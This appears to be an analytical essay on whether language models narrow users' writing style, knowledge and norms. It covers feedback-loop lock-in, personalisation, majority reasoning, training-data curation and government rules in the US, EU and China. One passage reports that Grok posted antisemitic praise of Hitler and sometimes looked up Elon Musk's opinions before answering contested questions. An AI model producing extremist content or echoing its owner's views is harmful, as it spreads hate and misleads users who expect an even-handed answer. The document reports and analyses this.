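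Rios-Sialer gives a reason to worry about repeating even harmless norms. When models leave out whatever is unusual, minorities lose most, but everyone else also loses alternatives that might have helped them make sense of their own lives. The harm is supposed to come from many omissions that each look small. If so, its size depends on how much model text affects users.

### Effects on style, knowledge and norms

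The evidence is strongest for the claim that models make people's writing style more alike. That evidence does not establish that they narrow people's knowledge, and neither finding would establish that they strengthen norms.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, work since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. For each month from 2018, they measured how much writing complexity varied within three groups of texts: Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. This variance trended downwards in all three after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, but the change sped up after the release.

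The researchers also used a detector of machine-written text to estimate how much of each month's writing came from AI. These estimates helped predict later changes in variance for stories and abstracts, but not for news. The timing is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, though much else changed in those years. The result for stories is also fragile, because it comes from a statistical model with 20 months of lags and fewer than seven years of data.

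The study's best-known figure, a fall in variance of 21 to 50 percent, comes from a smaller experiment. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. The largest drop, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama rephrased the stories. But when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. The models mostly preserved meaning, with 87 percent of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The experiment is good evidence that style can converge while content stays the same.

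Writing style also gives clues about the author. Classifiers that predicted authors' traits from their texts were less accurate after rewriting, and their errors skewed toward labelling authors as Democratic, older or male. Readers who rely on the same cues might misjudge what sort of person holds a view, and so how widely it is shared, but the study tested only classifiers.

For knowledge, the most direct evidence compares chatbots with web search. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, such as the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They broke the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity,

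*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. The result can be read as the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse. Two claims with equal shares have a diversity of 2. With shares of 70 and 30 percent it is 1.84, and with 95 and 5 percent it is 1.22.

The top 40 Google results for a topic had an average diversity of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Search was therefore at least 18.7 percent more diverse than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the method understates the diversity of search. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly gives 18.7 percent as GPT-5's shortfall relative to search, which is about 16 percent.

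More encouragingly, diversity rose over three years in every family of models except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. It rose further when models could draw on web pages. But Wright and colleagues also found that large models were less diverse than small ones. On topics specific to one country, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language version for five of the eight countries checked.

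Very few people read 40 web pages on the Berlin Wall or ask about it in 200 ways, so these figures describe what a whole population might come across, not what one person learns. A wider range of claims is also no benefit if the extra claims are false. The study counted claims in text, so it cannot show that chatbot users end up knowing less.

There is less evidence about norms. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which writing with an opinionated model shifted users' views, and another by Bai and others in which model-written messages persuaded people on policy issues. Models can therefore change opinions, at least when someone sets them up to take a side. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) suggests a subtler route, agenda-setting, in which the information that is easiest to find influences which issues people think about and, through that, their attitudes. None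 of this work measures the effect of years spent reading ordinary, unprompted answers that mostly reflect common views.

Even a large effect would not be wrong in itself. Parents, teachers and newspapers pass on norms, and most people would object only if the norms were bad or the influence was hidden or hard to escape. A defender of the sixth premise must therefore explain how language models differ. One answer is that a few models are used by very many people and then trained on what those people write.

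### How a feedback loop could lock norms in

Lock-in is a state in which dominant views persist because the means of changing them have weakened. Regina Rini forecasts that machines will learn from echoes of their own output, a loop that might lead to lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a similar idea mathematically.

In the model, a group of people use one AI adviser to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone takes a noisy measurement and tells the adviser what they now believe, and the adviser combines these beliefs and reports back. The adviser gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's evidence as equal to one's own. People go wrong because they treat the adviser's report as independent evidence, when it partly consists of what they told it earlier.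 They therefore count their own evidence twice, and they count it again after telling the adviser the result.

If there are *N* participants including the adviser, each trip through the adviser and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 people and weights of 0.09, this factor is 0.81, and the echo of an old measurement fades to 12 percent of its original strength after ten round trips. With weights of 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and the echo grows to 6.7 times its original strength. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if the factor is at most 1. If it is greater, the group almost certainly never reaches the truth, because chance errors from the first few rounds grow faster than new measurements can correct them. In their numerical tests, the group became confident of a false value every time.

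The model applies only to quantities with a true value, and many moral questions may not have one. It could still apply to norms through the expectations Cristina Bicchieri describes, such as beliefs about what other people disapprove of. For example, the number of colleagues who disapprove of talking about salaries is a matter of fact, and people in an office could become certain that most do when few actually mind.

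How likely lock-in is depends on how the adviser combines people's confidence. The threshold is easy to cross with 100 people because the adviser adds it up. If the adviser averaged it instead, λ₁ would be 1 ÷ (*N* − 1), and the factor would equal λ₂, which stays below 1 as long as people trust the adviser less than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows, and that fact-checking and the AI's independent abilities also work against lock-in.

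They then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court. Opinions on it were split at first, averaging near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, but after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The group ended near one extreme or the other on all four topics tested.

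The researchers told these simulated people to consult the expert and update their views, so some agreement was expected. The move to an extreme is more surprising, but it may be a quirk of the model used to simulate every role. Real people are also influenced by friends, opponents and events.

Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a public collection covering a year of conversations with ChatGPT models, using 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and counted messages as more diverse when two randomly chosen concepts were further apart. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

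If models learn from users and influence them in return, diversity should also start to fall faster when a newly trained version replaces an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three replacements the researchers could examine. In a further analysis of the most active 1 percent of users, the effect was in the same direction on all six measures of diversity but statistically significant on only two.

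Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and are unsure what caused the drops. A new version may attract different users, or the same users with different tasks. Their measure also tracks the subjects people write about, not their opinions. A hundred users who disagree about gun control would count as less diverse than a hundred who raise unrelated subjects and agree on all of them. A year of falling diversity also doesn't show that people had become less able to change their minds, which lock-in requires.

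### Whether personal models would keep people different

If the problem comes from everybody using the same language model, giving each person their own might help. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out when this would help with writing style. In their mathematical model, each writer has a fixed preferred style and a pressure to conform, λ, between 0 and 1, which pulls them towards the AI's style. Each personal AI learns a share ρ from its own writer and the rest from everyone.

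In the long run, the difference between any two writers shrinks to this fraction of the difference between their preferred styles:

(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ).

Suppose λ is 0.8. If the AIs learn only from the population as a whole, so that ρ is 0, two writers keep 20 percent of their original difference. They keep 33 percent if ρ is 0.5, 71 percent if it is 0.9, and all of it if each AI learns only from its own writer. Variety therefore survives best when personalisation is nearly complete. In this model, retraining a shared AI on what people write with its help changes the style they converge on, but does not bring equally conforming writers any closer together.

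The result depends heavily on the assumption that preferred styles never change. A student who has written with an AI since age ten may have no earlier style to return to.

Thejaswi and colleagues limit their claims to style, and personalisation seems less attractive for norms. An assistant that learned only from its user would preserve differences of opinion between people by repeating each person's own opinions back to them. Qiu and colleagues object that this replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, however, a small chamber is much harder to lock. With one person and one adviser, the factor is λ₁ × λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if at least one of them gives the other's evidence more weight than its own.

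A different remedy is to add randomness to the advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates researchers who take advice from an AI. In one design, the AI picks at random from the best tenth of the options instead of always recommending the best. This is meant to keep researchers on different paths without giving any of them poor advice. Random advice about norms would be awkward, because two sisters who asked whether to take in their father might get opposite answers by chance.

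### Kenward and Sinclair's dilemma

Developers who want to avoid locking in today's norms could try to build in better ones. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that this may fail too. They use "moral machines" to mean machines that use some representation of values to act or to advise people, such as a self-driving car that must hit either three adults or two children. The term excludes fire alarms, although people approve of what they do.

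Kenward and Sinclair argue that developers will normally encode the prevailing consensus, because people trust machines whose judgements match their own and companies want to sell machines that people trust. Users then hand over decisions to these machines, as even some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma, and lose practice in deciding for themselves. Kenward and Sinclair compare the result to English employment law, in which rules written for masters and servants survived long after they had stopped suiting modern workplaces, partly because newer rules relied on them.

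Moral change has historically come from minorities who persuaded a majority through argument, example and sacrifice. To the extent that people rely on a language model's advice on a question, such minorities cannot persuade them. People also often profess higher standards than they live by, and advice based on how most people behave may give them an excuse by reassuring them that they are doing enough.

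Encoding more progressive values has its own difficulties. Reflecting prevailing norms has "a sort of democratic legitimacy", whereas progressive values would reflect the outlook of the engineers who picked them. Users might also reject those values. Psychologists have found that people belittle those who seem morally superior, especially when the advice goes against what they want to do. People also discount the views of outsiders, and machines are extreme outsiders. Machines cannot set an inspiring example or make sacrifices, so they must rely on giving reasons, which Kenward and Sinclair regard as one of the least effective ways to persuade.

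They need a standard of their own to call any change progress, and they deliberately keep it minimal. By this standard, values have improved if they lead people to behave in ways that make catastrophic, large-scale suffering much less likely, without a matching increase in human rights violations. Other changes may also count as progress. Climate change is their main example of why the matter is urgent. Current norms permit the behaviour that causes it, so machines that reflect those norms would help people continue that behaviour.

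The two halves of the dilemma seem to assume different users, some who defer to machines and some who resent them. The halves are consistent if people defer only to advice they already find agreeable. But Kenward and Sinclair were guessing when they predicted resentment, since they knew of no research on how people react to progressive advice from machines and wrote before chatbots were in wide use. They may also have underestimated how well giving reasons works, since chatbots changed people's opinions in later experiments. This weakens the psychological objection to progressive machines but strengthens the objection about legitimacy, because engineers bear more responsibility if their values can spread.

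The argument for treating prevailing norms as legitimate also depends on developers finding out what those norms are. Mismatches between popular text and opinion surveys show that a corpus of such text is a poor way to do this. A self-driving car must steer somewhere, but a chatbot doesn't have to take a side. It can explain a disagreement and leave the decision to the user.

### Training a model to follow moral change

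Tianyi Qiu, who led the work on lock-in, had earlier led an attempt to avoid this dilemma. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that models should learn how values change, so that developers need not fix a model's values at today's consensus or choose better ones by hand. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3 on each century's writing. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their time. The researchers summarised each model's answers to 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews as 19 numbers.

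The researchers then set three tasks for methods of training an AI. In the first, the AI must keep up with people's values as the centuries pass. In the second, it must predict the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI's answers also become training text for the simulated people, and a method scores well if those people still develop as real people did in history.

Some of the methods retrain the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. Others extend the recent trend and train on the forecast. If approval of a practice fell from 60 to 50 percent between two centuries, a straight-line forecast for the next century would be 40 percent.

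Forecasting brought no clear advantage. On the task of anticipating later values, the best method that only followed current preferences scored 31.7, and the best forecaster scored 31.3. With feedback, a forecaster came first by 39.0 to 38.6. The researchers call these results exploratory and say that their historical models reflect real changes in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all of the text is in English.

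The scoring in effect treats later values as better, because a method earns more points the closer it comes to the values of later centuries. The project's developers say that they assume no particular direction of progress, and relying on history does spare engineers from choosing one. But societies sometimes get worse. In a country that was becoming more comfortable with slavery, a method that forecast well would train its AI to be even more comfortable with it. The AI would then reproduce where the majority's views were heading instead of where they currently stood, and a reformer who opposed the trend would have the same complaint as before.

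### When a majority is likely to be right

All of this assumes that existing norms may well be mistaken. There is a well-known mathematical reason to trust majorities, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person has a 55 percent chance of being right, and nobody's vote depends on anybody else's. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

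Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101. This comes to about 84 percent. The average number of correct votes is 55.55, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority goes wrong only when the count falls about one standard deviation below average. With 1,001 voters, the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. People who are each barely better than a coin can together be almost infallible.

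If millions of people have considered how to treat a neighbour, the norms they agree on might have an advantage over any one person's ideas, including a philosopher's or an engineer's. A model that repeated those norms would be passing on the judgment those people share.

However, the theorem holds only when its conditions are met. If each person has a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right only 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. A shared prejudice has this effect, and nobody can tell from the vote alone whether each voter is more likely to be right or wrong. Copying is just as damaging, as when some of the 101 voters adopt one person's vote while everyone else still decides independently.

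| Size of the group that votes as one | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 (nobody copies) | 84% |
| 11 | 73% |
| 21 | 58% |
| 31 | 55% |

If 21 of 101 people vote as one and their leader is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 80 are right. On average 44 of them are, so this happens only about 7 percent of the time. Once 31 people vote together, the majority is hardly more reliable than the leader alone, even though the other 70 still think for themselves.

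Popular text contains a great deal of copying. Early votes influence later ones, newspapers reprint one another's stories, and prolific posters express the same opinion hundreds of times. Language models could add to this copying. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites findings that people who rely on one system can make systematically correlated errors. If 31 of the voters asked the same assistant and did as it suggested, they would be the block in the table's last row. The feedback model of lock-in describes the same mistake of treating a copied opinion as an independent one.

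Copying a good source, however, can make the majority more accurate. If an assistant were right 90 percent of the time and all 101 people followed it, the majority would also be right 90 percent of the time, which is better than they could do independently. The theorem therefore gives no reason to avoid reliable advisers, but it does mean that agreement among their followers is not additional evidence.

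The argument that the majority is likely to be right applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether diners should tip 20 percent may not be such a question. When there is no correct answer, the case for following the majority has to rest on something other than accuracy.

### Equal respect and useful conventions

One such reason is fairness. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority decision because it gives each person's view the most weight possible while weighing everyone's equally. Someone who overrules the majority, even wisely, treats some people's judgement as worth more than others'. By this standard, a developer who replaces common norms with better ones shows users less respect than one who leaves the norms alone.

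This is a serious objection to overconfident developers, but it supports less than it seems to. Waldron is concerned with laws, such as speed limits, where a community has to settle on one rule despite disagreement. A community doesn't have to settle whether grown children should take in their parents, and a family that decides against it overrules nobody. An assistant that presents only the majority's view on that question may show too little respect for people who disagree, because it leaves their views out. The argument also requires a fair count of people, which a corpus does not provide when one person can write a thousand posts.

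Shared norms are also useful, sometimes just because people share them. A country can drive on the left or the right, as long as everyone there does the same. A newcomer who asks an assistant which side to drive on needs the majority's answer, because any other answer would put them in danger. Much of etiquette is similar, because it lets strangers predict one another. Repeating such conventions does some good and, in most cases, no harm.

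Thejaswi and colleagues' model includes both the benefit and the harm of conformity. In a second version, writers choose how far to move from their own style towards the AI's. They gain clarity by moving (*b*), lose something by writing unlike themselves (*c*), and value being different from other writers (θ). If *b* is 3 and the other two are 1, each writer does best by going two-thirds of the way, but the group would be better off if everyone went halfway, which would make diversity 2.25 times as high. Writers go too far because they ignore what their own distinctiveness is worth to others. If nobody values difference (θ = 0), individual choices are also best for the group and conformity does no harm.

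The exact numbers depend on convenient assumptions, including that no two writers depart from the AI's style in similar ways, but the main point applies fairly well to norms. θ is close to zero for the norm of which side of the road to drive on. But people can learn from neighbours who raise children or care for the old differently, and each household that conforms leaves the others with one fewer example.

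### Tradition as a defence

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether unoriginal output is a fault. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, slides for a workshop on AI and culture, Shalizi (2026) argues that language models generate text by formula, and that human culture is also fairly formulaic, "and that is OK". Formulas are traditional, so Shalizi describes generative AI as the mechanisation of tradition.

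The slides quote the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, from intellect, the intelligence a community has stored in signs and habits. Barzun's clearest example is the alphabet. Creating it took many individual acts of intelligence, which nobody now has to repeat to write a letter. Norms might work similarly. A person who follows the customary steps for consoling a widow draws on what earlier people learned about grief and does not have to work out how to be kind from scratch.

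Programmable Mutter's *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* develops a remark by Shalizi into a comparison between language models and storytelling. Storytellers make particular stories from a common stock of characters, phrases and plots, and people likewise produce particular texts from the large body of generic material in a language model. On this view, a complaint that models repeat what is common would apply equally to folk tales, wedding speeches and most good manners.

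This is a good reply to anyone who thinks repetition is bad in itself, but it does not establish that a given tradition, such as foot-binding, deserves to continue. Oral storytelling also changes differently from an assistant's advice. Albert Lord, whose study of oral epic Shalizi cites, found that singers composed each performance from familiar formulas, so the tale varied with the singer and audience. A listener who disliked an episode could tell the singer, who might leave it out the following night. People who dislike an assistant's advice about ageing parents can argue with it, but the next family to ask will probably get the same advice unless the developer acts on their objection.

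## Leaving the choice of texts to developers, curators or the state

People who dislike an assistant's advice about ageing parents might ask its developer to train it on different texts. Someone chose the current texts, and even a developer who kept everything on the web would be using a lopsided record. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) gives examples of gaps that exist before collection begins. Gestapo officers burned their files at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution, and social stigma discourages women in the United Arab Emirates from photographing their faces.

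The majority view also depends on whether one counts posts, writers or adults, and none of these is the natural unit. In the imagined town that disagreed about reading teenagers' messages, most of the forum's posts expressed a view that most writers and most adults did not hold. A developer who copies such a forum unchanged gives every post equal weight, whether or not they have considered the choice.

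### Five points of choice

Suppose people caring for ageing parents swap advice on a small web forum. At least five decisions affect how much an assistant learns from them.

1. *Crawling.* If few sites link to the forum, a crawler may never fetch it. A developer could also buy text or send people to collect it, and usually does neither for a forum like this.
2. *Filtering.* Chatty first-person posts tend to get low scores from quality filters, so a government leaflet on home care may stay in the corpus while the forum drops out.
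3. *Repetition.* A developer may train the model on the leaflet seven times and on a surviving forum post once.
4. *Tuning.* Someone picks the example answers and decides who will compare answers. Raters who have never cared for a parent may prefer the reply that recommends a professional.
5. *Written principles.* A document such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution may tell the model to leave family decisions to the user, whatever the forum and the leaflet advise.

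Ceron and colleagues suggest that differences in curation may have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics, because the political stances in the corpora they compared were so similar. But those corpora all consist mainly of English text that was already online, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if someone collected text from people who rarely post.

### The case for developers

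Developers make nearly all of these decisions today, and there are good reasons to let them continue. Customers blame them when a model does harm, so they have a motive to choose well. They also know things about the system that outsiders can only guess. The DCLM team, for example, had to train and test models to learn that the filter that best matched human judgement produced a worse model.

Competition is supposed to limit developers' power over the choice of texts. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) compare AI systems to newspapers, which may each be biased, but readers can choose among them or read several. They call this neutrality through diversity. They also note that US law protects companies' speech, and that in 2024 the Supreme Court treated content moderation as part of that speech. The Court was considering moderation by social media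 platforms, and choosing text to train a model is less directly a form of speech.

The main objection to leaving the choice to developers is that it gives private companies power with little accountability. Users can't vote out the people who choose the texts, and they can't switch to a model with better texts if no company discloses which ones it used. Fisher and colleagues concede most of this. They write that neutrality through diversity requires companies to disclose their systems' biases, which was not common practice in 2025. They add that most models at the time had a liberal bias. They also doubt that the industry can govern itself, because developers' incentives may differ from the public good and a few large companies hold most of the power.

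Their formal definition of diversity shows another weakness in the newspaper comparison. It requires the variance between models' answers to exceed some threshold. Two models at opposite extremes would easily meet this requirement, even though neither would express the views of most people, which would lie between them.

### Grok and the plan to rewrite human knowledge

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, was unusually frank about how a developer might use this discretion. On 21 June 2025 he posted on his social network, X, that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain the model on the result. He said that models trained on uncorrected data learn too much garbage. He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant claims that are politically incorrect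 but true.

The complaint about garbage is reasonable, since correcting a wrong date on a web page is better than hoping that a model will learn the right one from other pages. But it is hard to decide what counts as an error. Grok can correct a page only from what it has learned or can look up, so a mistake that it shares with its sources would remain.

A single editor would also tend to leave mistakes that resemble one another, and Krestnikov's experiments suggest that training weakens uniform errors less than scattered ones. A rewrite could therefore remove most of the errors in a corpus but make the rest harder to correct through training. Opinions raise a different problem, because opposing a ban on cars, for example, is not in itself an error. An editor who removes a page for doing so changes the mix of views in the corpus.

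The first results had little to do with the training corpus. In early July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and apologised. It said that a change to code outside the language model, live for about 16 hours, had led Grok to echo X users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI then changed the instructions again.

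The most visible product of the rewriting idea is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, which xAI opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Many were close copies of Wikipedia articles and carried a notice saying so, so the rewrite began with text that volunteers had written. Outsiders cannot tell how much rewritten text went into later versions of Grok, because xAI does not publish its training corpus. The company also sued to block a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires developers to post a summary of their training data.

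Public embarrassment worked as a check in July, when xAI reversed a bad change within a day, because the posts were public and grotesque. But if a developer removed a paragraph about caring for parents from ten thousand training documents, nobody outside the company would see anything embarrassing.

### The archivist's method

Jo and Gebru want people who collect training data to learn from archivists, who have argued for decades about what to keep. They call the usual way of building a corpus laissez-faire, because developers take what is easy to get. Archivists instead commit to a subject or a group of people first, and then look for the material.

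They illustrate the steps with the Hoover Archives at Stanford, whose staff they interviewed. A mission statement sets out the subjects the archive covers. A collection policy turns this into rules on what to acquire and where to look. Archivists then appraise each possible acquisition, asking whether it fits the mission, whether it is rare, whether its origin is authentic and how valuable it might be to later generations. Finally, staff go through the acquired material folder by folder and may discard items that are irrelevant or too private. Committees handle the first two steps and professional curators the others. Archivists keep records of these decisions, including what they left out.

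Jo and Gebru then apply the method to WebText, the corpus of Reddit-linked pages behind GPT-2. They draft a mission statement it might have had, saying that the corpus was for research on language models and not for commercial use. They also draft one for a companion corpus of English from Americans who seldom write online, and list groups that collectors should seek out, such as older people, rural residents, people with poor internet access and residents of immigrant neighbourhoods. Collectors could record oral histories from these groups or draw on archives that communities already run.

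Curators have to give their reasons before they know how a model will score, which is the method's best feature. Many archivists also belong to professional bodies with ethics panels, which can expel members who violate the code. That risk gives archivists some protection against an employer who wants them to lower their standards. Engineers who assemble a corpus have no equivalent protection.

Experts have their own blind spots, however. According to Jo and Gebru, archives concentrated on governments and social elites until the rise of social history in the 1960s, when they began recording other people's lives in earnest. Jo and Gebru also accept that selective collecting concentrates power in archivists, and that political pressure could set the agenda. They answer that several layers of review spread power more widely than leaving the job to one engineer. This is true, but large companies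 also have more than one person working on their data.

A curator's preferences are also harder to detect in a language model than in an archive. A historian who distrusts an archive's selection can still read each letter with its author and date attached, whereas a language model's user receives a blend of documents without those clues.

### What curation would cost

Jo and Gebru acknowledge that full-time staff and careful records would be expensive for large datasets. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists over ten trillion tokens of text, or about 7.5 trillion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, reads 27.6 million words a year. Reading the corpus once would take roughly 270,000 years of full-time work. At $50,000 a year, that would cost over $13 billion, not counting time to discuss the texts.

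Appraising sources instead of pages takes far less work. In the public replica of WebText, about 3,110 web domains supplied most of the documents. At half a day per domain, one curator could appraise them in about seven years, or a team of seven in one year. A corpus drawn from the whole web would have many more small sites, and a forum for carers would be among them.

Curators could also check a finished corpus by reading a random sample. With 4,000 documents, they could estimate the share with some feature to within about 1.5 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, however large the corpus is. At five minutes per document, the reading would take one person about two months. The method fails for rare subjects. If one document in 10,000 discusses ageing parents, a sample of 4,000 would probably include none of them. To find those documents, curators would need a classifier, which would bring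 back some of the crude scoring that curators were meant to replace.

People can therefore write the policy, judge the biggest sources and audit samples, but a machine has to apply the policy to individual pages. Keeping records would take comparatively little work. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, advise developers to write down why they made each decision, why they rejected the alternatives and what they gave up. An entry might explain why a filter removes first-person advice, and someone could then object to that reasoning.

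### Neutrality in US government contracts

Governments, at least elected ones, have the strongest claim to speak for a whole population. They can also compel companies to act. The United States, the European Union and China have used this power over language models in very different ways.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order covers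 only government purchases, and it describes the government as rightly hesitant to regulate models on the private market.

A model that leans left because English web text leans left would seem to comply, since the order restricts only judgements encoded "intentionally". A developer who adjusted the model to remove that leaning, however, might be encoding a judgement intentionally. The order also lets companies satisfy the second principle partly by disclosing such things as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) or test results.

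Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. Agencies must obtain at least a company's usage policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and a summary document about the model, system or data. For some uses, they may also ask what the company did in pre-training and post-training that affects accuracy, and whether it modified the model to comply with another government's rules. The guidance does not require a list of training sources. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

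The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then had to turn the principles into contract terms. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare its first two drafts. The March 2026 draft named DEI as an example of dogma. The June draft dropped the example but required contractors to "ensure" neutrality rather than just make commercial efforts towards it. It also listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The government could test models without notice, using questions it did not have to reveal in advance.

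Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft of the GSA's AI clause. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as much softer. It drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements and requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. Companies must also report any material change that increases bias within seven days.

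US policy has moved from judging what a developer intended towards judging what a model produces. A developer who never chose a political leaning could pass a test of intent but fail a test of output. The result of an output test would depend largely on which questions officials ask.

The clause slightly favors openness. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), contractors don't have to pass its requirements on foreign control down to suppliers of "fully open models", meaning models whose developers have published the training data as well as the code and parameters.

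### Disclosure in the EU and content rules in China

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, following an official template. The Act does not require any particular viewpoint. The disclosure rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine companies that break the rule up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

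Companies filling in the template name the large public datasets they used and, for pages they crawled themselves, list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content. This would show whether a model learned from a particular newspaper but not how much, because the template does not include sampling weights. The size bands are also wide. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, and Anthropic's "over ten trillion" is the top band. The summary contains little information about the views in the training text, as one would expect, since the EU designed it largely to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

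China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, prescribe a viewpoint. Companies that offer such services to the public must uphold core socialist values and must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power. Training data must come from lawful sources, and companies must take steps to make it more accurate, objective and diverse.

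A technical document from February 2024, the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Companies must reject a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful, and the first category of harmful content is material that violates core socialist values. Staff must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished corpus, and 98 percent must pass. Companies also test the model on two sets of questions. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5 percent of those it should answer, which cover subjects such as China's political system and history.

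| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | Sellers to federal agencies | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of services to the public |
| Viewpoint required | Objectivity, with tests for ideology | None | Core socialist values |
| Rules on training text | No list of sources required | Public summary of sources | Exclusion of sources with too much banned content |
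| Main sanction | Loss of the contract | Fines | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

China's rules show that a government can control training text in detail, down to the sources and the number of documents that someone must read. They also show how easily a government can use such control for its own benefit. If developers must remove a minority's arguments for changing the political system from the corpus, that minority can hardly persuade anyone through the resulting assistant.

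### Khoo's case for regulating machine speech

In the 2020 symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, Justin Khoo argued that free speech can require some regulation of what machines write, although people who value free speech often assume that it rules out any. He first argues that bots do not speak in the sense that free speech protects, because, like parrots, they string words together without intending to communicate.

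Khoo argues that the reason for protecting free speech is also a reason to restrict bots that derail discussions or spread falsehoods about a group. On the standard liberal view, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, free speech is valuable because it sustains a marketplace of ideas in which people can voice unpopular opinions and discover the truth together. The marketplace works only if others can hear sincere claims and take them seriously, which crowds of such bots prevent. One might object that the person who runs the bots is speaking through them, as through a megaphone. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about money in *Citizens United*, when it held that the government may not limit spending on political speech. Khoo accepts that the two arguments succeed or fail together, and argues that both fail on these grounds.

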